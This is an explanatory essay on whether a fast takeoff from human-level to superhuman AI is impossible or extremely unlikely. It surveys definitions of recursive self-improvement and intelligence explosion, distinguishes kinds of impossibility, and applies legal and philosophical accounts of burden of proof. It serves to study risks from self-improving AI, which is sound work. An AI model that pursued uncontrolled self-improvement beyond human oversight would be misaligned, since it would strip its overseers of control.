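# Is a fast takeoff from human-level to superhuman AI impossible or extremely unlikely, and who bears the burden of proof?

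## What a fast takeoff is

A takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. A fast takeoff is a short one. Some researchers expect the transition to take months or less. Others expect it to take decades, and some hold that a fast takeoff cannot happen or is too unlikely to plan for. People often confuse this last view with the claim that machines will never match people, but someone can accept that human-level AI is coming and still deny that far more capable AI will quickly follow.

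Human-level AI can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people can, such as writing software, planning a clinical trial, or running a firm's accounts. Superhuman AI is far better than the best human experts across nearly all of that work. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is only narrowly superhuman. Many authors call roughly human-level AI "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and superhuman AI "superintelligence". A takeoff from human-level to superhuman AI counts as fast if it takes about a year or less. That threshold is a convention, and several well-known authors set a much shorter one.

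People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. This loop can run through hardware, with better chips, or through software alone, with better algorithms and training data. Software is quicker because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while making better chips requires factories that take years to build. When software alone keeps AI progress accelerating, with the stock of computing hardware fixed, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion.

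AI companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement means. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some apply the phrase whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. In the loose sense, it has been happening for years, because engineers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. It had not begun in the strict sense by September 2026, when Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, always under human supervision.

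Self-improvement could cause a fast takeoff, but either can occur without the other. Weak self-improvement could continue for decades without producing a sudden jump in capability. A fast takeoff could also have another cause, such as the "hardware overhang" described in CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety. In a hardware overhang, the world has enough chips to run a huge number of human-level systems before anyone has the software for one, so the first such system is soon copied many times.

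### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) sketched the idea early. Good suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then spending slightly more to reach "the baby Newton and better". People would teach that machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good predicted that an "explosive development in science" would follow.

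The most quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, an ultraintelligent one might cost only twice as much. The passage on the intelligence explosion doesn't specify how long it would take, so it is compatible with an explosion lasting a weekend or a century.

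Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, had "little doubt" that if machines can equal people at all, someone could build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). Vinge expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030 and thought it would probably unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and offered only the rise of humankind as an analogy. Vinge later distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one (*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, 2005). A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors.

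In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in public blog posts. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, building on earlier inventions. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself until the rest of the world could no longer keep up, an event that participants nicknamed "foom".

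The philosopher Nick Bostrom then brought the idea to a much wider public. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) described a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle is quicker than the last, and the process reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, developed this idea into a scale of takeoff speeds, and most later definitions were adapted from that scale or written in opposition to it.

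### How short is "fast"?

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. In the summary given by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom counts the takeoff as complete when a system reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond what all of humanity can manage together. A system could be far better than any single expert well before then.

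In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy rather than by the time between two levels of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). World output has lately grown at about 3% a year, a pace at which doubling takes more than two decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth at about six times the present rate.

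Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI, that squeezes years of advances into months or less. The definition uses the ratio between this pace and the pace progress would otherwise have kept, so it doesn't need an agreed point at which AI becomes human-level. It does need a way to measure how much progress happens in a year, and Chan and colleagues concede that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely.

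Tom Davidson, a co-author of that paper, had earlier measured takeoff over a different period. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 summary of a long report, takeoff runs from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them. This takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence separately, and his best guess is under a year if nothing holds it back.

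A hypothetical timeline shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2027 and reaches human level at the start of 2031. Eight months later, at the end of August 2031, it is far better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

| Definition | What it measures | The eight months of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year threshold | Time from human-level to superhuman AI | Fast |
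| Bostrom's three bands | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Moderate |
| Vinge, 2005 | Length of the whole transition | Too short for soft, far too long for hard |
| Christiano | Order of the doublings of world output | Fast or slow, depending on the economy |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress compared with the earlier pace | An explosion only if the same ground would otherwise have taken years |
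| Davidson | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Outside the measured span, which took four years |

Whether the takeoff was fast by Christiano's definition depends on what the economy did before 2031. Suppose AI stayed mostly inside the companies that built it, and world output grew by 3% a year until the summer of 2031, then doubled during 2032. That takeoff was fast. If instead weaker AI had spread through offices and factories from 2027 on, and output had grown by 19% a year, it would have doubled over the four years to the end of 2030. The takeoff would then have been slow, even though the eight months were the same. World output can also jump suddenly when the technology has improved gradually. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a hypothetical AI sector that improves gradually for years but is too small to affect world output until it is close to overtaking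 the rest of the economy.

To apply Chan and colleagues' definition, we also need to know how fast AI was improving before. If the progress made in those eight months would have taken ten years at the old rate, AI improved fifteen times as fast as before, which is plainly an intelligence explosion. But if AI was already improving so quickly that the same progress would have taken one year, it sped up by a factor of only one and a half. The takeoff would still be fast in calendar time, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

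The timescale matters to any claim that a fast takeoff is impossible or extremely unlikely. A sceptic who has minutes or days in mind may not disagree with someone who expects eight months. Even strong evidence against a takeoff in a hundred hours doesn't count against one in eight months unless it also applies to takeoffs that last months.

### What speed is not

People regularly confuse the speed of a takeoff with its date. The date depends on how long it takes to build human-level AI, and the speed depends on how long it takes to get from there to superhuman AI. In 2009, when human-level AI did not look imminent, Bostrom wrote that it might take decades or centuries to arrive, but that the step from there to superintelligence was likely to be much quicker. It is just as coherent to expect human-level AI next year and forty years of gradual improvement after it. Someone who thinks each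 improvement in AI is hard to find will usually expect both a late arrival and a slow takeoff, so the two beliefs tend to go together, but neither implies the other.

The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. To a newcomer it sounds like "a long time from now", but in Christiano's sense it implies that AI transforms the economy earlier, before the most powerful systems exist. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that this misunderstanding has wasted a lot of time and may mislead policymakers, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

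Those words can also mislead, because smoothness is a different property from speed. Progress is continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if it jumps. A quantity that doubles every month for eight months ends up 256 times as large without ever jumping. CeSIA makes the same distinction and describes continuity as a measure of surprise. A fast takeoff can be continuous, and a slow one can include sudden breakthroughs separated by long flat stretches. Critics of fast takeoff often cite a historical record of smooth technological progress. Such a record is evidence against jumps, but it is evidence against speed only if there is some further reason to think that smooth progress cannot also be fast.

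Takeoffs also differ in whether one developer pulls ahead of everyone else. The literature calls an outcome with one dominant developer unipolar and an outcome with several comparable ones multipolar. Much of the 2008 debate was about this difference. Hanson doubted that a single project would outstrip the world, but he still expected rapid change, and has argued that machine intelligence could let the economy double in a matter of months. Speed affects polarity because it changes how much a lead matters. In the imagined history, a rival eight months behind the leader would reach human level just as the leader became superhuman, while the same lag would matter far less in a thirty-year takeoff. But a fast takeoff could still be multipolar. If three companies reached human level in the same month and kept copying one another's methods, as AI developers often do, all three could become superhuman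 together in August.

### Why "human level" is not a moment

Any definition that measures how long a takeoff lasts needs a starting point, but AI abilities do not all reach human level at once. The systems of late 2026 are superhuman in parts of mathematics and weaker than people at other work. They sometimes beat human experts at AI research tasks, such as predicting which research ideas will succeed. Yet Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Such systems have no single level of ability to compare with a person's, and they may reach human level in the remaining fields years apart.

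The length of a takeoff depends partly on which field we count from. Suppose AI passes skilled people in mathematics in 2025 and in the last major kind of cognitive work in 2031, and is far beyond them in every field by 2032. The takeoff lasts seven years if we count from 2025, but only one if we count from 2031. If AI counts as human-level only once it can do nearly all cognitive work, the takeoff starts late, when AI is already far ahead in many fields and has less left to improve. A sceptic can fairly point out that this definition makes a takeoff more likely to count as short.

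Skill at AI research drives the self-improvement loop. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate this research before most other work because it is largely digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. If they are right, the loop could reach full strength while AI is still worse than people at many jobs, and some of the acceleration would come before AI reaches "human level" by the ordinary definition.

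## How "impossible", "extremely unlikely" and "not shown" differ

Sceptics about fast takeoff can mean at least five different things. From the strongest claim to the weakest, they are:

1. Human-level AI is impossible.
2. Superhuman AI is impossible.
3. A fast takeoff is impossible.
4. A fast takeoff is extremely unlikely.
5. Nobody has shown that a fast takeoff is likely.

Each claim entails all the claims below it. If no machine can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, then no machine can do it far better, and a takeoff can neither start nor finish. Landgrebe and Smith argue this way in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, holding that human-level AI is "for mathematical reasons impossible" and concluding that we needn't fear anything beyond it. An impossible event has a chance of zero, which is below any threshold for "extremely unlikely". If the evidence as a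 whole makes something extremely unlikely, nobody can have used that evidence to show that it is likely.

None of these steps works in reverse. In particular, a low chance of a fast takeoff implies nothing about whether human-level AI is possible. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding argues that sudden change is "quite unlikely", partly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth. But he also thinks that AI could come to dominate the world gradually, over decades or even centuries, and that such scenarios may be highly likely. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*, was once skeptical about when human-level AI would arrive, which is a separate question from how fast a takeoff would be. He said "It might happen someday", but probably not in the next couple of centuries.

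"Not shown to be likely" is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% would agree that nobody has shown it to be likely, if "likely" means more than even odds, but would think "extremely unlikely" is badly wrong. Many people who worry about a fast takeoff could therefore accept the weaker claim without changing their minds.

Even a proof of the strongest claim, that human-level AI is impossible, would not by itself rule out very fast progress in some fields, unless the proof also covered AI research. An AI might be far better than any person at AI research, mathematics and engineering, yet never be able to learn to run a courtroom or negotiate a treaty. It would be only narrowly superhuman, so no takeoff from human level would have happened, but it could still have improved enormously within a year in the fields it is good at.

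### Kinds of impossibility

Something is logically impossible if its description leads to a contradiction. The standard example in computing is a program that solves the halting problem, which means working out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, as a perpetual motion machine would. Something is practically impossible if logic and physics allow it but nobody can do it with the methods, money and time available.

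AI researchers have proved some things impossible. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty results that bear on the field, including Arrow's theorem about voting systems and several limits on predicting or controlling AI. They note that several of these lack proofs, such as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. No result on the list rules out a fast takeoff. None rules out human-level AI either, but that is weaker evidence, because they assume from the start that goal-achieving intelligent behaviour is computable.

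Their survey also covers intractability, where a problem has a solution but finding it would take more memory or computing power than anyone could have. This is the closest that mathematics comes to practical impossibility. Such results usually concern a whole class of problems and leave particular cases open, so it is easy to read too much into them. William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every large set, but people can solve some versions of the problem.

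These kinds of claim are easy to confuse, and Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, accuses Landgrebe and Smith of doing so. He distinguishes the "Epistemic Cannot", that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems such as the brain, from the "Logical Cannot", that no such method could exist. He says they assert the Logical Cannot but offer evidence only for the Epistemic Cannot. Whatever the merits of their overall case, the distinction is sound, because mathematicians may yet find a method that nobody knows now, unless a theorem rules it out.

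Whether something is practically impossible depends on the date and on how much time is allowed. Nobody could fly an aeroplane across the Atlantic in 1903, but two people did in 1919. Nobody can build a chip factory in a week, but companies build them in a few years. "Practically impossible" also often just means, in Rapaport's words, "so difficult that it might as well be impossible". Used that way, it means that something is improbable, and the claim should come with a numerical probability.

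### What would refute each claim

| Claim | What would refute it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible | A working example, or a sound demonstration that someone could build one | Superhuman AI is impossible |
| Superhuman AI is impossible | The same for superhuman AI, however slowly it came | A fast takeoff is impossible |
| A fast takeoff is impossible | One coherent route that takes about a year or less | A fast takeoff is extremely unlikely |
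| A fast takeoff is extremely unlikely | Evidence that puts the chance well above the stated threshold | Nobody has shown that it is likely |
| Nobody has shown that a fast takeoff is likely | Evidence that makes it more likely than not | The takeoff never happens |

The standard for a coherent route to a fast takeoff depends on the kind of impossibility claimed. To refute a claim of logical impossibility, the route only has to be free of contradiction. To refute a claim of physical impossibility, it must also obey the laws of nature. To refute a claim of practical impossibility, it must also consist of steps that people and machines can complete in the time allowed.

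A route can pass all of these tests and still be very unlikely. The philosopher Luciano Floridi offers a good comparison in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). A relative you have never heard of might just have died and left you $10 million. This involves no contradiction, breaks no law of physics, and has happened to people, but it is too unlikely to plan around. Good's story of machines designing ever better machines is a possible route to a fast takeoff. If the story is consistent, a fast takeoff is not logically impossible, but the chance of one could still be 50% or one in a million.

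The same reasoning works against overconfidence on the other side. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, and one coherent way for it not to follow is enough to show that "unquestionably" is too strong. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, suggests that designing machines might be like playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. In that case, the intelligence of self-improving machines would grow barely faster than linearly. The post calls this kind of diminishing return "very plausible" but adds that "We can't know for sure". It therefore gives a reason to doubt "unquestionably" without claiming that an explosion won't happen. More sceptics should stop there or supply the further argument that the stronger claim needs.

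### How small the numbers have to be

"Extremely unlikely" has no agreed meaning, and many people who use it give no figure. Suppose it means a chance below 1%. Two calculations illustrate how much a sceptic has to believe to get that low. Their inputs are invented, so the results are not estimates.

The first separates the chance that human-level AI arrives from the chance that it then takes off quickly:

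P(fast takeoff) = P(human-level AI by some date) × P(fast takeoff, given human-level AI by that date)

Suppose one person puts the chance of human-level AI by the chosen date at 80%. For the overall chance of a fast takeoff to be below 1%, they must put the chance of a fast takeoff given human-level AI below 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%. Someone who gives human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then can give a fast takeoff after it a 10% chance and still reach an overall figure of 1%. The two might describe fast takeoff in identical words, though the first is confident that the transition would not be fast and the second mostly doubts that human-level AI will arrive by that date.

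This matters when the evidence changes. Suppose a sceptic gives human-level AI a 10% chance, and a fast takeoff a 9% chance if human-level AI arrives, for an overall figure of 0.9%. Progress in AI then persuades the sceptic to raise the 10% to 80%. If the 9% stays the same, the overall figure rises to 7.2%. To keep it below 1%, the sceptic would need new evidence that a takeoff would be slower, which progress in AI is unlikely to provide.

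Sceptics often list obstacles that could stop a fast takeoff, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take too long to run. If each obstacle has a 50% chance of stopping a takeoff, and getting past one doesn't change the odds of getting past another, the chance of a fast takeoff is at most 50% with one obstacle, 25% with two and about 1.6% with six. It takes seven obstacles to bring the chance below 1%, to about 0.8%. With only four, each would need a chance of just over 68% of stopping the takeoff.

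Real obstacles probably aren't independent. AI that can get around a shortage of data may well also be able to get more out of each chip, so a takeoff that survives one obstacle is more likely to survive the next. Suppose the first obstacle stops a takeoff half the time, but a takeoff that has got past every obstacle so far has a 70% chance of getting past the next one. It then takes twelve obstacles, not seven, to bring the chance of a takeoff below 1%. If getting past the first obstacle guaranteed getting past the rest, the chance would stay at 50% however many there were. Getting past one obstacle can also make the next one harder, for instance by using up money needed for it, and then fewer than seven could be enough.

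People can overcount the obstacles to a fast takeoff. An obstacle should count only if it could prevent a fast takeoff, and one that lengthens the takeoff from eight months to eleven would not. People can also count the same obstacle twice under different names. For example, "chips are scarce" and "experiments need too much computing" overlap heavily.

A sceptic who accepts an argument that a fast takeoff is impossible should usually still give a fast takeoff some probability, because hardly anyone should be certain that such an argument is sound. If the sceptic is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% if it weren't, their overall estimate is 2%, which is low but still twice the 1% threshold.

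### From "unproven" to "improbable"

Writers often move between these claims, sometimes in one sentence. In a passage from *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* quoted by Mind Matters (2018), the AI researcher François Chollet observes that billions of human brains have come and gone and that none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He calls this "a purely empirical statement", then concludes that a single human, in a single lifetime, "cannot design intelligence". But the fact that nobody has done something doesn't show that nobody can. The same reasoning would have implied in 1953 that nobody could run a four-minute mile. Chollet's observation is some evidence that the task is very hard for one person working alone, but it doesn't establish impossibility, and people at AI companies work together.

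Mind Matters reported the essay under a headline calling the idea "very unlikely", and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted its opening under the softer title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Readers have therefore seen the same argument presented as a case for impossibility, improbability and implausibility. The title of Tim Dettmers's December 2025 essay on the physical limits of computing, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, is a flat prediction. OODA Loop's short notice of the essay, which has the same title, similarly softens the claim to say that AGI "may never emerge", which is compatible with a 90% chance that it does.

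Floridi at first distinguishes the impossible from the unlikely, writing that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". Floridi calls it implausible because "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", and concludes that any concern about superintelligence is "laughable". But not knowing how to begin building something is a reason to be unsure when it will happen, and only a weak reason to be sure that it won't. Floridi also requires true AI to understand things as people do, while granting that machines "outperform us in ever more tasks" despite being no cleverer than a toaster. If human-level AI is defined by what it can do, such machines could reach that level, and Floridi's argument wouldn't apply to them.

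A 2025 news summary on Slashdot quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as denying that there is any "automatic, omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem". That is surely right, but it would be an easy mistake to conclude from it that superhuman AI is impossible. An AI could outdo human experts without being omniscient, since they aren't omniscient either.

The most important slide is from "there is no good argument for it" to "it probably won't happen". It occurs within one sentence of *Summary*, Riley Harris's summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's work. Harris reports that we don't have enough evidence to believe the singularity hypothesis, and then that "we should consider it unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges". The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which is a stronger claim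 than that a fast takeoff will happen.

Thorstad's wording also varies in strength. The abstract of the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), calls the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "scientifically implausible". In the *Philosophical Studies* version, Thorstad calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker charge, and explicitly declines to argue that the hypothesis is physically impossible. Thorstad recommends "low credence" there, later calls the hypothesis "improbable", and also remarks that its "falsity" should be "uncontroversial". The journal version closes with the modest claim that the growth assumptions are "less plausible than its advocates suppose". That would be true if the advocates put the probability at 90% and the right answer were 60%.

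Thorstad does have a way to argue from "undersupported" to "improbable". A footnote explains that an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, meaning its probability before we consider the particular arguments for it. If the singularity hypothesis starts out very improbable and the arguments for it are bad, it stays very improbable. This inference is valid, but the low final probability comes entirely from the low prior. Someone who starts at 20% and finds every argument for a fast takeoff worthless is still at 20%, other things being equal.

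A lack of good arguments for a claim is evidence against it if we would expect to have found some by now had the claim been true. Suppose we would have a 60% chance of finding a convincing case for a fast takeoff if one were coming, and a 30% chance if one weren't. If we look and find no convincing case, the 20% probability of a fast takeoff falls to 12.5%. To bring it down to 1%, our failure to find a good argument would have to be about 25 times as likely if no fast takeoff were coming as if one were, and it is hard to see why it would be.

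Refuting a sceptic's argument has the same limits. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the reply assesses only Chollet's particular arguments and doesn't try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He points out that an argument that an explosion is impossible can be bad even if its conclusion is true. If Chollet's argument fails, an explosion seems no more likely than it did before Chollet made it.

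Believers in a fast takeoff also shift between stronger and weaker claims. The notes to a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, include the complaint that people keep "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". Retreating to a weaker claim is fine if the conclusions are weakened to match. But someone who starts with Good's "unquestionably", retreats under pressure to "nobody has ruled it out", and still asks for the same drastic precautions has given up the argument for those precautions.

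## What a burden of proof is and how it is assigned

When believers in a fast takeoff argue that nobody has ruled it out, sceptics often answer that believers have to prove their claim. Believers may reply that sceptics have to disprove it, because so much is at stake. Both sides are appealing to a burden of proof, and both can be right, because people use the phrase for several different duties.

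### The legal model

The idea comes from the law. Courts have to reach verdicts even when the facts remain unclear, so they need a rule about who loses if neither side makes its case. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, links the burden of proof to this uncertainty. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can win without proving anything. In most civil cases, the side making the claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means a more convincing case than the other side's. The philosopher Douglas Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, explains that the criminal standard is high because convicting an innocent person is a worse injustice than freeing a guilty one.

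Courts also use presumptions, which let them infer one thing from another until someone produces evidence against the inference. If a person disappears without explanation and nobody hears from them for more than seven years, a court may presume that they are dead. Anyone who disagrees then has to produce some evidence that the person is alive. Godden and Walton (2007) argue in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* that presumptions shift the burden in ordinary arguments too.

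Legal burdens of proof settle what a court should do, which may differ from what anyone should believe. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury 2008) describes a New Zealand case in which police found marijuana in a man's pocket. The judge ruled that the search was unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. The court treated the man as innocent without concluding that he was. Similarly, believers in a fast takeoff can lose a debate by failing to prove their case, but that wouldn't show that a fast takeoff won't happen.

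Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, report that the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) called the use of the legal model in everyday argument a "hasty transference". A court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a threshold of proof. Two people discussing a question may only want to become more or less confident, which requires no threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that an ordinary argument still has the structure of a trial, because someone who sets out to prove a thesis has to do so by the end and may have to defend each smaller claim along the way. Both points seem right, but they concern different duties.

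### Three burdens and a ladder

A **dialectical burden** is the duty to give reasons for a claim one asserts in a discussion. An **evidential burden** is the amount of evidence needed to move a belief from its starting probability to a stated level. A **practical burden** is the duty to show that an action is safe, or that a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, before anyone takes it.

An example from Dare and Kingsbury, with one character added, shows how these can fall on different people. Tim hires a handyman to clear leaves from his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own. A neighbour says that Tim's ladder will break.

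The neighbour has made an assertion, so she has the dialectical burden. If she can't say why the ladder would break, the others can reasonably ignore her. The handyman has used hundreds of similar ladders, and fewer than one in a hundred have broken. He would need strong evidence to believe that this one will, so he faces a heavy evidential burden. Tim wants somebody to climb the ladder, so he has the practical burden of showing that it is safe, even if the neighbour has no reasons for her claim.

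*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) explains this last burden by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose finishing the job is worth £100 to the handyman and a fall would be as bad for him as losing £100,000. Climbing is worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is below 100 ÷ 100,100, or about 0.1%. If he thinks the chance is 1%, he should believe that the ladder will hold but still refuse to climb it.

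When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, there is no practical burden. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road. Going left by mistake is as bad as going right by mistake, so the driver should take whichever road the evidence favors, even slightly.

We have to compare the consequences of acting and of waiting before we can say who has the practical burden of proof, and this includes burdens on AI developers. In a case that Walton and Macagno take from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore, one man wants an investor to put money into his property and another man opposes it. If the investor stays in doubt, he keeps his money, so the man seeking it has to persuade him. But the burden doesn't always fall on the person who wants action, because, as Walton points out, doing nothing sometimes has serious consequences too. A doctor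 who waits for proof that an emergency patient is in danger may lose the patient.

### Whoever asserts must prove

Philosophers have proposed many rules for assigning burdens of proof. Some assign the burden by the form of a claim, others by how strongly people believe the claim or by the consequences of getting it wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argues in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy* that none of these rules helps when we inspect it closely. The popular rules do work in some cases, though, and we can usually say why.

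The best-known rule for assigning the burden of proof is that whoever asserts a claim must prove it. Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, describes a disagreement about how far this rule extends. "Dialectical egalitarians" hold that people must defend any assertion that someone challenges, while "dialectical foundationalists" hold that, for some assertions, a challenge alone does not create this duty. Rescorla sides broadly with the egalitarians. Aijaz and colleagues are closer to the foundationalists. In their example, a stranger at a party says that his name is Chris, and anyone who doubts it should explain why before he has to produce a passport.

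The disagreement hardly matters for fast takeoff. "A fast takeoff is likely" and "a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely" are both controversial forecasts, unlike telling people your name, so on either view someone who asserts one of them should be ready to defend it.

Whether sceptics have a burden of proof depends on what they say. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other merely casts doubt on it. A sceptic who says that nobody has shown a fast takeoff to be likely is in a dissent and only has to find fault with the arguments on offer, but one who says that a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely has a thesis to prove. Wording that thesis as a denial does not remove the burden, because "There will not be a fast takeoff" means the same as "AI will either take more than a year to get from human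 level to superhuman or never get there", which is an assertion about the future.

Claims of impossibility carry an especially clear dialectical burden. The philosopher William Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, holds that anyone who calls something impossible owes an argument unless the impossibility is obvious. This is a sensible rule for a discussion, but a sceptic's silence isn't evidence that a fast takeoff is possible, because someone can have good grounds for a belief they fail to defend. Rescorla's companion paper, *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, gives separate accounts of defending a claim and being justified in believing it.

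The rule also has exceptions that depend on who has access to the evidence. In most countries, taxpayers have to prove what they earned because they keep the records, even though the tax office claims that they owe money. Dare and Kingsbury compare this with used-car sales, where the seller knows the car far better but the buyer often has to check it, because the buyer has a motive to look for faults that the seller would rather not mention. Both arrangements are meant to bring out the truth with little effort.

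The weight of the burden also depends on how easily someone can meet it. Aijaz and colleagues retell a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told him he had written an essay demonstrating why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did play it from memory, and the man accused him of lying. Steuermann could have refuted the essay in a few minutes at a piano.

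### Defending the status quo

Another common rule puts the burden of proof on whoever departs from the accepted view. According to *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a conference paper on the media debate about astrology and similar subjects, ordinary arguments generally work this way. Accepted views often have a lot of evidence behind them, and the rule saves people from going through all of it whenever someone objects.

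Dare and Kingsbury think this makes the burdens look more unequal than they are. Supporters of an established theory and supporters of a new one both need good evidence, but the established theory's supporters have already collected theirs and can point to it. If they never had much evidence, the fact that everyone agrees with them shouldn't add any support.

Their main example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. In 1983 two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting a link with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one of their studies every patient with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium, and nobody without gastritis did. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected their report for its annual meeting, one of eight rejections among 67 submissions. A double-blind trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, but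 the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

Doctors did have one good reason to be cautious. Dare and Kingsbury quote a critic of the usual story who points out that acid-reducing drugs were very safe and healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks, while the early antibiotic treatments had side effects. That was a reason to demand strong evidence before changing the treatment, but not a reason to think that acid caused the ulcers. The status quo can affect who has the practical burden of proof, but by itself it isn't evidence of what is true.

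It isn't clear what the status quo is for AI. A fast takeoff looks like a radical departure from the slow, steady growth of the world economy, but AI systems have improved enormously in a few years, and someone who starts from that trend can see a sudden levelling-off as the departure. If the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a departure from the status quo, each side can assign it to the other.

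### Proving a negative

Mathematicians routinely prove negatives, though people often say it can't be done. Euclid, for example, proved that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. This means no finite list contains every prime, so there can't be a largest one.

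Outside mathematics, many negative claims are easy to establish beyond reasonable doubt. You can show that there is no milk in the fridge by opening the door, or that you weren't in Leeds on Tuesday night with video of yourself in Lisbon at the time.

A negative is hard to prove when there are too many places to look, or when the other side can explain away whatever you find. Aijaz and colleagues imagine someone who claims that the Crimean War was faked. This person could dismiss any record of the war as a forgery, so trying to disprove the theory is a waste of time and its supporters should have to produce the evidence. In Walton's more ordinary example, a customer loses the receipt for a dress and demands compensation from a dry cleaner whose books have no record of it. The judge rules for the cleaner. The customer could have proved that the dress arrived by keeping the receipt, so it would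 be unreasonable to make the cleaner prove that it didn't.

The claim that no route leads to a fast takeoff is hard to prove because it covers every method anyone might ever invent, and nobody can check them one by one. A sceptic would need an argument that covers every case at once, such as one showing that any fast takeoff would break a law of nature. Anyone who asserts the claim still has to support it, however difficult that is, because they could always make a weaker claim instead.

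### How much evidence a claim needs

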